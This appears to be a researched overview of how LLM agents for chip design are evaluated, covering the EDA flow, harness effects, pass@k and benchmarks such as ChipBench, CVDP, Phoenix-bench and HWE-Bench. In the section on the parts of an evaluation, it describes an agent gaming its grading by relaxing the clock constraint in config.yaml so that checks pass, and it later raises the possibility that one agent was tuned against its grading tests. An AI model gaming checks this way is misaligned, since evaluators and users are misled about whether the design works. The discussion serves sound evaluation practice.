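# Evaluating LLM agents on chip design: benchmarks, metrics and what they measure

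## The chip-design flow and what an evaluation of an agent consists of

Chip design turns a description of what a circuit should do into a drawing that a factory can use to manufacture it. A modern processor has billions of transistors, so engineers do very little of this by hand. They write code in a hardware language and pass it through a chain of programs that simulate the circuit, choose its logic cells, position them, wire them together and check the outcome. These programs are called electronic design automation (EDA) software. Since about 2023, researchers have been connecting large language models to this software, at first to answer questions about the tools and later to operate them. Benchmarks for such systems consist of design tasks and a fixed way of grading the results.

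### From code to layout: an 8-bit counter

An 8-bit counter is about the smallest circuit that goes through every stage. Its whole specification is to add one to an 8-bit number at each tick of the clock and return to zero when the reset input is low. *LibreLane*, a tutorial from the German research institute IHP for its open manufacturing process, takes this circuit from code to finished layout. LibreLane itself is an open-source program that runs the separate EDA tools in the right order.

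The designer first writes the specification as register-transfer-level code (RTL), which states what the circuit stores and computes in each clock cycle. For the counter, this is one short file, counter.sv, in a version of the hardware language Verilog. A second file, config.yaml, has four settings, including a clock period of 10 nanoseconds (a frequency of 100 MHz). The clock period constrains every later stage, because the circuit the tools build must finish its addition within 10 nanoseconds.

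Simulation runs the code on an ordinary computer before any hardware exists. A testbench, which is also code, drives the clock and reset inputs and compares the output with the expected count. It finds only the errors that its author thought to test for. The division error in Intel's Pentium processor rarely affected results, and changed them by at most 61 parts per million when it did. Nobody noticed it until the chip had been in production for months, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

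Synthesis then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic cells and the connections between them. The cells come from a process design kit (PDK), the package of rules, cell libraries and device models for one manufacturing process. The counter becomes eight flip-flops, cells that store one bit each, plus the few gates that add one to the count.

The circuit has no physical layout until floorplanning, which gives it an outline and a power grid. Placement then gives every cell a position. The clock signal has to reach all the flip-flops at nearly the same moment, so the next stage builds a clock tree, a hierarchy of amplifying cells called buffers between the clock input and the flip-flops. In the tutorial, a root buffer and three further buffers feed the counter's eight flip-flops. Routing draws the metal wires. Another tool then extracts the resistance and capacitance of those wires,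 which slow the signals, and the flow exports the layout as a GDS file, the format sent to the factory.

The last checks before manufacture go by the name of signoff. LibreLane's *Newcomers’ Tutorial* describes four:

- The design rule check (DRC) compares the layout with the factory's geometric rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires. LibreLane runs it in two programs, Magic and KLayout, because each has blind spots.
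- Layout versus schematic (LVS) works out which circuit the drawn shapes actually form and compares it with the netlist. It catches short circuits, broken connections and missing parts.
- Static timing analysis calculates when signals arrive at the end of every path and flags those that come too late or too early.
- The antenna check looks for wires that could collect enough charge during manufacture to damage a transistor.

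The table gives the file and the tools for each stage. It draws on ocdcpro's *Digital Flow*, part of an online guide to open-source chip design, and on the more than 70 LibreLane steps listed in the same guide.

| Stage | File produced | Open-source tool | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL design | Verilog source (.v, .sv) | none: a person or agent writes it | Verilator for suspect code; Verilator or Icarus Verilog for simulation |
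| Synthesis | Netlist (.v) | Yosys | A check for logic that Yosys could not map to cells; first timing estimate |
| Floorplan and placement | DEF, a text description of the layout | OpenROAD | Interim timing analysis |
| Clock tree | Updated netlist and DEF | OpenROAD | Interim timing analysis |
| Routing | Routed DEF | OpenROAD | Antenna check, routing-rule check, search for unconnected pins |
| Extraction | SPEF, the wires' resistance and capacitance | OpenRCX | OpenSTA uses it for the final timing analysis |
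| Export | GDS | Magic, KLayout | DRC in Magic and KLayout; LVS in Netgen |

Each step writes its logs and outputs to its own directory, and the run ends with a file of final metrics. An evaluator can therefore see at which stage a design failed.

The tutorial run ends with the design passing its antenna, LVS and DRC checks. A counter that counted down instead of up could pass them too, because LVS compares the layout with a netlist that already contains the mistake. Timing analysis doesn't check whether the circuit's function is correct either, as the LibreLane tutorial points out. Checking that requires simulation or a formal proof against the specification.

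The counter so far is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), whose function is permanent once the factory has made it. The same RTL could instead go onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a finished chip with a grid of configurable logic blocks and wiring. The flow then produces a configuration file that the user loads onto the chip and can replace later. Synthesis for an FPGA targets small lookup tables instead of a factory's cells, and the FPGA vendor's own software usually does place and route. Area in lookup tables can't be converted to area in square micrometres, so results for the two kinds of chip need separate comparisons.

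All of this is digital design, where a wire carries a zero or a one. In analog design, voltages vary continuously, and the engineer picks individual transistors and their sizes, rather than synthesizing a circuit from RTL, to reach targets such as gain or power consumption. The standard test is a SPICE simulation, which computes voltages and currents at the level of single transistors. The values measured in the simulation are the agent's result, and they are compared with the targets.

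### Agents: a model and its harness

A language model by itself takes in a prompt and returns text. An agent is a language model plus a harness, the program that lets it edit files and run tools. According to *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026), the harness runs the loop between model and tools, manages context, passes on tool calls, enforces the stopping rules and returns the result. For physical design, the stages from floorplan to layout, *Agentic AI for Physical Design R&D* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the system change tool settings or source code and refine its solution according to measured quality, so a script that issues the same commands every time does not qualify.

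An agent can pass many more tasks when it can revise its work using feedback than when it gets only one try. *Large Language Models in Physical Design* (Wu, Dey and colleagues, 2026) reports results for OpenROAD Agent, which writes scripts for the layout tool OpenROAD. Its harness runs each script and returns any warnings and errors to the model, which then tries again. The larger version uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that the developers trained for the task. It passed 80.00% of the tasks with a single script. Three independent tries raised this only to 81.49%, while feedback raised it to 94%, in 1.19 rounds on average.

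Feedback did not make up for missing knowledge of the tool, though. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, without the special training, rose only from 3.57% to 14%. The differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves, because these models are old by the standards of late 2026 and the loop mostly fixed calls to the wrong function and wrong arguments.

Because the harness handles so much of the task, a score measures the model and harness together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers regularly present as progress in models. There is little reason to expect chip-design scores to be less sensitive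 to the harness, given how much it must do to cut long tool logs down to a size the model can use.

Evaluators deal with this in two ways. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs all 14 of its models in one plain harness and avoids commercial harnesses because they change between releases, which makes scores impossible to reproduce. *When Agents Fail* (2026) crosses models with harnesses. Its main comparison, of three models in four harnesses with four repetitions of each task, came to 35,472 scheduled attempts. Using one plain harness takes fewer runs and is easier to repeat, but a buyer learns little from it about the product on sale. Crossing shows both how the models compare and how the products perform, but few evaluators could run that many attempts if each included a full place-and-route run.

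Agents also differ in what they produce. *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, 2026) sorts them into those that write settings and scripts for existing tools, those that rewrite the tools' source code, and those that produce parts of a design, such as a floorplan. An evaluator has to test these outputs differently because a floorplan concerns one chip, while a change to a placement program affects every chip later placed with it.

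By the autumn of 2026, the three big EDA vendors, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, were all offering agents. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that they build these agents largely on Nvidia's software and mean different things by "autonomous". In July, Synopsys (2026) announced what it calls fully autonomous, long-running agents for chip and electronics design, and claimed productivity gains of up to three times in analog design. It plans to make its Autopilot platform, with seven specialized agents, generally available by the end of the year, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that Cadence presented a "fully autonomous virtual engineer" in June. Siemens claims a more than tenfold speed-up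 in characterizing cell libraries, according to Futurum's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*. These figures come from the vendors, and productivity multiples are hard to interpret without knowing the task and the baseline.

### The parts of an evaluation

Testing whether an agent can design the counter requires a task, which is the request together with the conditions for success, in this case an 8-bit counter with reset that runs at 100 MHz in IHP's process. It also requires starting files, which might be an empty module with named inputs and outputs, or a large repository with a bug in it. The starting files affect the difficulty as much as the request does, since an agent that receives a good testbench has an easier job than one that must write its own.

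The agent then needs tools, here a simulator and LibreLane, which return compiler errors, waveforms and timing reports as feedback. A budget limits the tokens, hours or tool runs the agent may use in one attempt, meaning one fresh run on one task. A pass rate is hard to interpret without a stated budget. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) ran GPT-5.3 in a repeated loop on several sets of RTL tasks. It reports the pass rate after the first iteration separately from later ones, and cautions that even the first is not the rate for a single answer from the model without the loop.

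An independent evaluator judges what the agent submits, and the agent should have no access to that evaluator. Otherwise, an agent that cannot make the counter meet its 10-nanosecond clock could change the clock period in config.yaml to 100, and LibreLane would report no problems. In their roadmap, Ghose and colleagues name relaxed constraints as one of the superficial strategies that agents may learn. The evaluator can prevent this by copying only counter.sv into a clean directory, adding its own settings, and running tests the agent has never seen, such as a reset in the middle of a count or the step from 255 back to zero.

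Not every study separates the two roles. In the GPT-5.3 experiments, the loop accepted a design when it met the benchmark's own pass condition. This fairly measures whether the loop can reach a passing design, but not whether the agent would have recognized a correct design without the benchmark's tests, which an engineer with a new circuit does not have.

The last part of an evaluation is the score, which at its simplest is the share of attempts that pass. On its engineering blog, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls an attempt a trial and the judging logic a grader. It recommends running several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. It also defines the transcript as the complete record of a trial, including every tool call. The transcript is often the only way to tell whether a trial failed because the design was weak or because a tool crashed.

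### How chip design differs from software

For a software benchmark, it is usually enough to check whether the program passes its tests. In physical design, Ghose and colleagues point out in their roadmap, a flow can run to completion and still give an unusable result: the layout may miss its timing, break the factory's rules, or use more power even though the agent improved the quantity it was optimizing. A counter that takes 12 nanoseconds to add correctly passes every ordinary RTL simulation but is useless at 100 MHz, where a clock cycle lasts only 10 nanoseconds. Among designs that do work, one may be half the size of another. Designers also have to trade off timing, power and area, so there may be no single best answer to grade against.

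Time is the next difficulty. The sample design that OpenROAD recommends to beginners takes a few minutes from RTL to GDS. For complete systems on a chip, the US defence research programme that funded OpenROAD set an aspirational target of 24 hours. An agent that learns from its results needs many such runs. ORFS-agent, which tunes the settings of the OpenROAD flow, launches 25 runs in parallel in each round, but only 12 for an image-compression circuit that takes longer. The roadmap paper considers full place and route too demanding for the inner loop of long projects and proposes checking designs in stages: code checks, compilation and simulation first, then synthesis with rough estimates, then physical checks on a reduced design, and the full flow only for candidates that pass the earlier stages. However, an estimate after synthesis can rank two designs differently from the finished layout.

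Evaluation is also limited by access to files and tools. The OpenROAD flow supports five open platforms, including IHP's, whose files anyone may download. It also supports five proprietary platforms from GlobalFoundries, Intel and TSMC, but non-disclosure agreements prevent OpenROAD from supplying their files. The leading commercial tools also require licences. Ghose, Kahng and colleagues complain that closed intellectual property restricts access to data and makes results harder to reproduce. Most people who run public evaluations therefore have to choose between open tools that anyone can rerun and commercial tools closer to what chip companies use. Results can vary even with open tools. Wu and colleagues warn that even a small change in tool version or design constraints can shift quality and runtime in ways that are hard to predict.

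## Choosing a benchmark for writing and repairing hardware code

Writing and repairing hardware code (RTL) is the easiest part of chip design to evaluate in public, because a free simulator can grade the result and no chip manufacturer has to share its files. Benchmark tasks range from writing a ten-line module to fixing a reported bug in a complete processor, and scores vary accordingly. The agent MAGE, for example, passes more than 95% of the tasks in one benchmark and 37% in another.

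### VerilogEval and RTLLM

NVIDIA researchers introduced VerilogEval in 2023, with tasks from HDLBits, a public collection of Verilog exercises. The model writes a single module from a description, and a simulation checks how the module behaves. *ArchXBench* (Purini, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version of VerilogEval came with two sets of descriptions, one written by people and one generated by GPT-3.5 from the solutions. The second, VerilogEval-v2, has 156 tasks. RTLLM is smaller, with 50 designs such as frequency dividers, signal generators and parts of a processor. Each comes with a description, a testbench and a human-written reference solution.

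Neither benchmark requires much code. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the reference solutions average 16 lines in VerilogEval-v2 and 46 in the second version of RTLLM. In both benchmarks, the solutions synthesize to a little over 30 logic cells per design. No VerilogEval module contains another module, although engineers normally build large designs out of smaller ones.

Agents now solve nearly all of these tasks. The highest single-answer score on VerilogEval-v2 cited in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is 63%, from GPT-4o. Agents that simulate and revise their code then reached 94.2% (NVIDIA's VerilogCoder) and 95.7% (MAGE, from the University of California San Diego). ChipAgents, a company that sells such an agent, reported solving 152 of 156 tasks (97.4%), only five more than VerilogCoder. Its announcement, carried by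 I-Connect007, is undated and does not name the underlying model. Some of the last four tasks may be unsolvable as written, since Pinckney and colleagues warn that errors in a benchmark can cap the achievable score. VerilogEval is still useful for checking that a new harness works, but it can no longer rank good agents.

### What pass@k measures

Because results vary between attempts, most of these benchmarks report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c attempts that pass. The estimate is

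pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The denominator counts all possible groups of k attempts, and the numerator counts the groups in which every attempt failed. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent makes 10 attempts at a module and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of attempts that passed. For pass@5, there are 252 possible groups of 5 attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252 = 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.83. It treats the observed 30% as the agent's exact pass rate, and it underestimates pass@5 on average over many experiments.

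The increase from 0.30 to 0.92 is useful only if someone can pick out a passing attempt from the five. In a benchmark, the hidden tests do this. An engineer who doesn't have those tests and picks at random has only a 0.30 chance of choosing a passing attempt. For an agent that works unattended, the chance that all five attempts pass may be more relevant. At a pass rate of 30%, this is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400.

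The choice of k in pass@k can also change which model ranks higher. On ChipBench's module-writing tasks, DeepSeek-Coder led DeepSeek-R1 at pass@1, 29.26% to 23.70%, but DeepSeek-R1 was slightly ahead at pass@5, 33.70% to 32.59%.

### Larger modules: ArchXBench and ChipBench

ArchXBench (August 2025) has harder circuits but mostly the same format. It has 51 designs on six levels, from simple adders to encryption cores, image filters and the convolution units of neural-network accelerators. A further level 0 holds trivial circuits. All the circuits mainly compute, and Purini and colleagues deliberately left out control-heavy designs such as memory controllers. Each task has a description, an interface specification and a testbench. The design must also have the requested architecture. If the task is to build a pipelined multiplier, which can accept new inputs before it has finished the old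 ones, a multiplier that works in several steps but isn't pipelined counts as wrong.

Purini and colleagues gave four models five attempts per design, without tools, and counted a design as solved if any attempt succeeded. By their count, o4-mini-high did best on levels 1 to 3, solving 16 of 30 designs. From level 4 upwards, the models failed almost every design. Only Claude Sonnet 4 solved any at those levels, producing a working pipelined floating-point adder and multiplier and an AES encryption core. These models are more than a year old and had no simulator, so the results are a poor guide to what a current agent can do, but the upper levels are still a reasonable place to test an agent's limits.

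ChipBench (February 2026) has three kinds of task: writing a module, repairing a module into which Yu and colleagues inserted a bug, and writing a reference model. A reference model is a program, here in Python or a C++-based language, that predicts what the hardware should output. Companies compare the hardware with it to find bugs. There are 89 repair tasks and 132 reference-model tasks. The modules in the writing tasks come from programming-contest sites and open-source processors, and average 62 lines and 439 cells. Six of them must use other modules, whose code is in the prompt. ChipBench grades a submitted module by comparing it with a reference solution on hand-picked cases and more than 1,000 random inputs.

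Models that did well on the older tasks did much worse on ChipBench. GPT-4o fell from about 65% on VerilogEval-v2 and RTLLM to 10.37% on ChipBench's module-writing tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash tied for the best score by a single model, 30.74%, while MAGE, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, reached 37.41%. Repair was easier, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.45% on it. The best score for writing Python reference models was 15.93%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yu and colleagues also tried giving the models the simulation waveforms that an engineer would use to find the bug, which helped in 8 cases and hurt in 13.

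ChipBench's scores need careful interpretation. The headline figures are unweighted averages of three categories of very different size, so each of the six hierarchical modules counts five times as much as a self-contained one. The paper gives the number of modules as 44, but *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), which presents an agent for writing RTL, counts 45. The larger number fits the results better, because the paper lists 29 self-contained modules but every score on them is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests there were 30. Some scores are also hard to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 1.11% on writing Verilog, far below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although its Python models of the self-contained circuits were among the better ones. An output-format problem seems a likelier explanation than a lack of skill.

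### CVDP: thirteen kinds of work

CVDP, the Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems, covers more of an engineer's work. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems from scratch, and Pinckney and colleagues kept 783 after checking them. Nine of the 13 categories involve producing code: completing, writing, modifying, reusing, improving and debugging RTL, and writing testbench stimuli, testbench checkers and assertions (statements about the circuit that must always hold). The other four test whether a model understands existing code.

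CVDP has 617 non-agentic problems, in which the model receives everything in one prompt and answers once, and 166 agentic ones, in which an agent works in a container with a small repository and can run tools. The agent may be given a testbench, but it never sees the reference solution or the test harness that grades its work. The repository contains only files that the task needs, so CVDP does not test whether an agent can find the relevant files in a large project.

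A CVDP score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the subset, because scores vary widely by problem type. In the original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 34% on non-agentic code generation, with 53% on debugging and 6% on testbench checkers. Grading the testbench and assertion problems requires Cadence's commercial simulator, Xcelium, and comprehension answers are graded by text similarity or by another model. *ChipCraftBrain* omits all of these and the agentic problems, leaving 302 of the 783. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of small models in agent harnesses, describes CVDP as having 336 problems.

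*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, March 2026) tested newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on the non-agentic problems, with 58.61%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (50.66%) and GPT Codex-5.3 (49.67%). All the paper's non-agentic scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 302, so it probably used the same subset as *ChipCraftBrain*.

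Giving models tools did not always improve their scores on the agentic problems. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 36.74% to 43.48%, but Gemini fell from 47.39% to 42.39% and Kimi K2.5 from 34.05% to 21.74%. With tools, an agent has to find the files itself and submit its answer by editing them, which gives it more ways to fail. In one run, Gemini had written plausible code for a random-number generator, but the simulator's output exceeded the model's million-token limit and the run crashed. A stricter system prompt, which told the agent to read every file, plan, edit and then verify, brought Gemini's score with tools back up to 47.61%. Adding more checking tools made little further difference.

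NVIDIA reports the highest CVDP scores in an undated blog post. Its ACE-RTL agent averaged 97.1% over the nine code categories with Nemotron 3 Ultra, 95.2% with Kimi K2.6 and 92.1% with GLM 5.2. ACE-RTL writes code, simulates it, analyses the failures and tries again. NVIDIA does not state whether the simulation feedback comes from the harness that grades the result. If it does, the agent was revising its code to pass the tests used to grade it. NVIDIA also made the benchmark, the agent and the highest-scoring model. Still, the agent scored above 90% with three different models, which suggests that CVDP has little room left to measure improvement in agents of this type.

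A harder successor may already exist. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6% on the two companies' new benchmark. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language report *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, the benchmark came out on 14 October 2026 and covers the full design process. Its score is therefore not comparable with one for RTL alone.

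### Test problems in the training data

A model that saw a benchmark's solutions during training can reproduce them without being able to design anything. Models have had the chance to see such solutions because HDLBits is public, ChipBench takes modules from open-source processors, and the fixes behind the repository benchmarks below are on GitHub. An agent with web access could also look up those fixes. Pinckney and colleagues had CVDP written from scratch partly because earlier benchmarks drew on public repositories, but CVDP has been public since 2025. NVIDIA reports filtering benchmark problems out of the training data it generated for Nemotron.

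The evidence that this has raised scores is only indirect. On ArchXBench, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a complete AES encryption core, a level 6 design, but no model completed a Dadda multiplier, a much smaller level 1 design that is less common online. Purini and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity from training, which is plausible, although the same model failed the AES decryption core, which is not much more obscure. GPT-4o's drop from 65% to 10% on ChipBench is weaker evidence, because ChipBench's modules are also larger.

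A better test would score an agent separately on bugs that developers fixed before and after its model's training cutoff. Benchmarks built from dated GitHub fixes make this possible. Until evaluators do this routinely, a high score on an old public benchmark deserves some suspicion, and a company choosing an agent should also test it on a few tasks from its own unpublished code.

### Repairing whole repositories: Phoenix-bench

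Most hardware engineers spend little time writing isolated modules from a clean description. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (Zou, Yu et al., 2026) introduced Phoenix-bench, which instead gives the agent a GitHub issue and the full repository. The table compares one of its tasks with a small module-writing task from CVDP. The CVDP task is typical in size of those in VerilogEval and concerns Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which neighbouring values differ in a single bit.

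| | Binary-to-Gray converter | hpdcache_pr33 (Phoenix-bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Write a module that converts a binary number of any width to Gray code | Make a configuration signal reach the part of a cache that needs it |
| Starting files | A short specification and a testbench | The full repository of the HPDcache project before the fix |
| Correct answer | One new file with one line of logic: `assign gray_out = binary_in ^ (binary_in >> 1);` | Matching edits in hpdcache.sv, ctrl.sv and ctrl_pe.sv, each of which passes the signal on to the next |
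| Main difficulty | Very little, since the prompt states the conversion rule | A keyword search can miss the upstream files, which do not mention the new signal yet |
| Grading | A hidden simulation script | Tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, plus tests that must keep passing |

Zou and colleagues started from 18,010 issues in 786 repositories and ended with 511 tasks from 114 repositories. Most (320) concern the design itself. The rest concern the build environment and tools, testbenches, synthesis problems such as timing warnings, and documentation.

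Each task has two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails on the buggy version and passes once the developer's fix is in place, which shows that it detects the problem. A pass-to-pass test passes on the buggy version and must still pass afterwards, so an agent cannot fix one function by breaking another. For example, one task from the OH hardware library has a fail-to-pass test that uses a module named oh_tristate. The buggy version has no such module, so the Verilator simulator stops. After the fix, the test drives the module's port with four values and checks that each one arrives.

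Repairs in Phoenix-bench are much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of Python repair tasks. The median fix changes 63 lines in three files in Phoenix-bench, compared with 7 lines in one file in SWE-bench Verified.

### How the agents compare

Zou and colleagues tested four commercial products and eight open-source harnesses. The table shows the commercial products, the best open-source combination, and an experiment in which three of the agents received feedback from the tests.

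| Agent | Model | Tasks resolved | Resolved after seeing the test log | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.6% | 84.0% | 432,000 |
| OpenAI Codex | GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 82.0% | 326,000 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.4% | not run | 254,000 |
| GitHub Copilot coding agent | GPT-5.3-Codex | 32.7% | not run | 148,000 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 75.9% | not given |

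The first three products are within six tasks of each other, and Zou and colleagues report single runs without error bars, so the order among them is not meaningful. The open-source harnesses differ much more. With GPT-5.2, OpenHands resolved 33.9% of tasks, SWE-agent 27.8%, Agentless 18.8%, Aider 16.2%, mini-SWE-agent 14.5%, ExpeRepair 11.7%, KGCompass 7.2% and Lingxi 6.3%. Replacing GPT-5.2 with DeepSeek-V3.2 inside OpenHands lowered the score by 8 percentage points, while keeping GPT-5.2 and replacing OpenHands with mini-SWE-agent lowered it by 19. OpenHands may lead partly because it used more tokens, 673 million over the whole benchmark compared with 46 million for SWE-agent.

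All four combinations of agent and model compared do far better on software than on hardware. Mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 scores 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified (software) and 14.5% on Phoenix-bench (hardware). OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-480B has the smallest drop, from 69.6% to 32.3%. Zou and colleagues conclude that hardware is a fundamentally different task. They argue that a software bug usually sits in one place along a chain of function calls, while hardware has many modules that run in parallel and are connected by signals, so the symptom may show up several modules away from the cause. Agents tend to edit the file where they see the symptom.

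Their failure data fit this account only partly. In 148 of its 314 failures, Claude Code missed at least one file that the developer had changed, and in 72 it reached every file but got the repair wrong. In the remaining 94 it changed no hardware file, which is hard to attribute to signals crossing modules. Failures concentrate in control-flow and state-machine bugs, as Zou and colleagues report, but mostly because these bugs are common. Claude Code failed 63% of those tasks, compared with 61% of all tasks. Testbench bugs look harder, with a 74% failure rate. The size of the repair matters too, but Claude Code and Codex resolved only 53.9% of the simplest tasks, where the fix changes a single place in one hardware file.

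Incomplete issue descriptions may explain part of the rest. An independent judge found key details missing from 26.5% of 102 sampled issues, and 37 of the 511 tasks have only a short title as their description. An agent can write a good module and still fail if the hidden test requires the name oh_tristate and the issue doesn't mention it.

*HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the best available check on this. It contains 417 bug repairs from six established open-source projects, including the security chip OpenTitan and several processors that use the open RISC-V instruction set. A model rewrote every issue as a self-contained problem statement, and a separate check compared each statement with what the tests cover. Cui and colleagues also checked that the tests would accept correct fixes that differ from the developer's. Agents had up to six hours and 500 steps per task.

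Under these conditions, Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 resolved 70.7% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 68.1%. On Phoenix-bench, Claude Code scored 38.6% even with the newer Opus 4.7. The seven models in HWE-Bench score between 73% and 81% on SWE-bench Verified, so Opus 4.6 lost at most about 13 points on hardware, far less than the 37 to 58 points lost in Phoenix-bench. Weaker models lost more, and Kimi K2.5 fell to 47.7%. Hardware repair therefore seems harder than software repair, but the drop is moderate for a strong agent with a clear bug report. The two benchmarks also use different projects, so the results do not show how much of the gap in scores comes from the clearer descriptions.

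### Two experiments on what the agents lack

In one of two experiments with extra help, Zou and colleagues told the agent which files the developer had changed. Claude Code's solve rate rose from 38.6% to 39.9%, and Codex and OpenHands gained almost exactly the same amount. With the hint, Claude Code solved 120 tasks that it had failed before, but it failed 113 of the 197 that it had solved. Zou and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the hint, which doesn't specify which lines to change or how, and may lead the agent to edit files that were fine.

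A simpler explanation is that results on single tasks may vary greatly from run to run. With the file list, Claude Code solved 43% of the tasks it had solved before and 38% of those it had failed, so the earlier result barely predicted the later one. Without a repeat of the original condition, nobody can separate this variation from the effect of the file list. Because 233 tasks went from solved to failed or the reverse, the net gain is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from file names, but it doesn't show that they cause harm. Three agents also gained the same amount to within a tenth of a point, which is odd when so many results changed.

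In the other experiment, the agent saw the error log from the failed test and could revise its repair once. This raised scores by 45.4 points for Claude Code, 44.0 for Codex and 42.1 for OpenHands. The second try fixed 232 of Claude Code's 314 failures, and the success rate was similar whether the agent had previously edited nothing (78%), missed a file (74%) or made a wrong repair (69%).

Two things inflate this result. First, the log comes from the same tests that grade the repair, so it can supply expected names, signal widths and values that the issue leaves out. The 84% is therefore not a score on held-out tests and should not be ranked against the 38.6%. Second, the agent gets another try at every task it failed. In the file-list experiment, a fresh run with little useful help solved 120 of the same 314 failed tasks. If a second try alone would have done about as well here, the log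 accounts for only about 112 of the 232 newly solved tasks, or 22 of the 45 percentage points gained. This is a rough guess, but running a second try without the log would provide a measurement.

Even 22 points would be a large effect, and it suggests that agents built for software can often make the right hardware repair once they have precise information about the bug. An engineer gets this information by writing a test that reproduces it. Agents often skip this step. Cui and colleagues found that the Claude models rarely compiled or simulated code on HWE-Bench and worked almost entirely by reading it. In Yubeaton and colleagues' CVDP runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a simulation in 27.2% of its correct attempts and 7.8% of its incorrect ones.

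Running the simulator more often is not enough, though. GLM-4.7 simulated in 96.7% of its runs and still scored well below Gemini, apparently because it made poor use of the output. On HWE-Bench, the Claude models came within 3 to 4 points of GPT-5.4, which used about four times as many tool calls. Developers who adapt a software agent to hardware should probably first get it to write a failing test from the bug report and understand the result, which looks more promising than improving its file search.

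### A rule for choosing

An evaluator should pick a benchmark whose tasks start from the same files as the intended job, unless the best agents already pass more than about 90% of them without help from the grading tests. The table lists the highest score reported for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Job it resembles | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval-v2 | Writing a very short module | 97.4%, ChipAgents, model not named, undated |
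| RTLLM | Writing a small module | Above 95%, MAGE, as of February 2026 |
| ArchXBench | Writing a computing circuit with a required architecture | 16 of 30 designs on levels 1 to 3, o4-mini-high without tools, best of five attempts, August 2025 |
| ChipBench | Writing or repairing a medium-sized module | Writing: 37.41%, MAGE with DeepSeek-V3.2; repair: 47.45%, Claude Opus 4.5 without tools; February 2026 |
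| CVDP | Writing, changing and testing modules in a small set of files | 97.1%, ACE-RTL with Nemotron 3 Ultra, average of nine categories, undated |
| HWE-Bench | Fixing a clearly described bug in an established project | 70.7%, Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, April 2026 |
| Phoenix-bench | Fixing a GitHub issue as users wrote it | 38.6%, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, November 2026 |

ChipBench suits an agent that will write new modules, as do the upper levels of ArchXBench if the modules do heavy computation. CVDP is the better choice if the job includes writing testbenches, provided the evaluator has an Xcelium licence, reports which CVDP categories were used, and doesn't let the agent use the grading harness while it works.

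An agent that will maintain existing code should be tested on HWE-Bench first, because a vague task description is less likely to cause a failure there. Its 245 OpenTitan tasks need a commercial simulator from Synopsys, but the other 172 run on Verilator, a free simulator. Phoenix-bench is worth adding when the agent will receive bug reports directly from users, with no engineer to fill in missing details.

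## Choosing a benchmark for physical design and complete layouts

Physical design turns a design's tested code into a layout. Benchmarks for this stage differ mainly in how much of the design flow the agent must complete. Tasks range from writing a single command for a layout tool to producing a finished GDS file from a written specification. An agent can do well on the small tasks and still never finish a layout, so an evaluator should first match the size of the tasks to the intended job.

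### Questions and single commands

Engineers control commercial layout tools with scripts written in Tcl. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 models on 353 tasks in five areas: knowledge of the field, reading tool reports, finding the cause of a problem, writing scripts, and running a complete flow. Most of the tasks are small. There are 90 knowledge questions and 210 scripts, mainly for Innovus and IC Compiler II, the place-and-route programs of Cadence and Synopsys, but only 10 complete flows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marks the written answers to questions against a rubric, and the grader compares the Tcl scripts with a set of accepted solutions.

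The models did much better on knowledge questions than on writing scripts for the tools. GPT-5.5 scored 80.4% on the knowledge questions and 73.3% on finding causes, but with one try it got 42.2% of the Innovus scripts and 45.5% of the IC Compiler II scripts right. The median model scored 73.7% on knowledge and 25.6% on Innovus.

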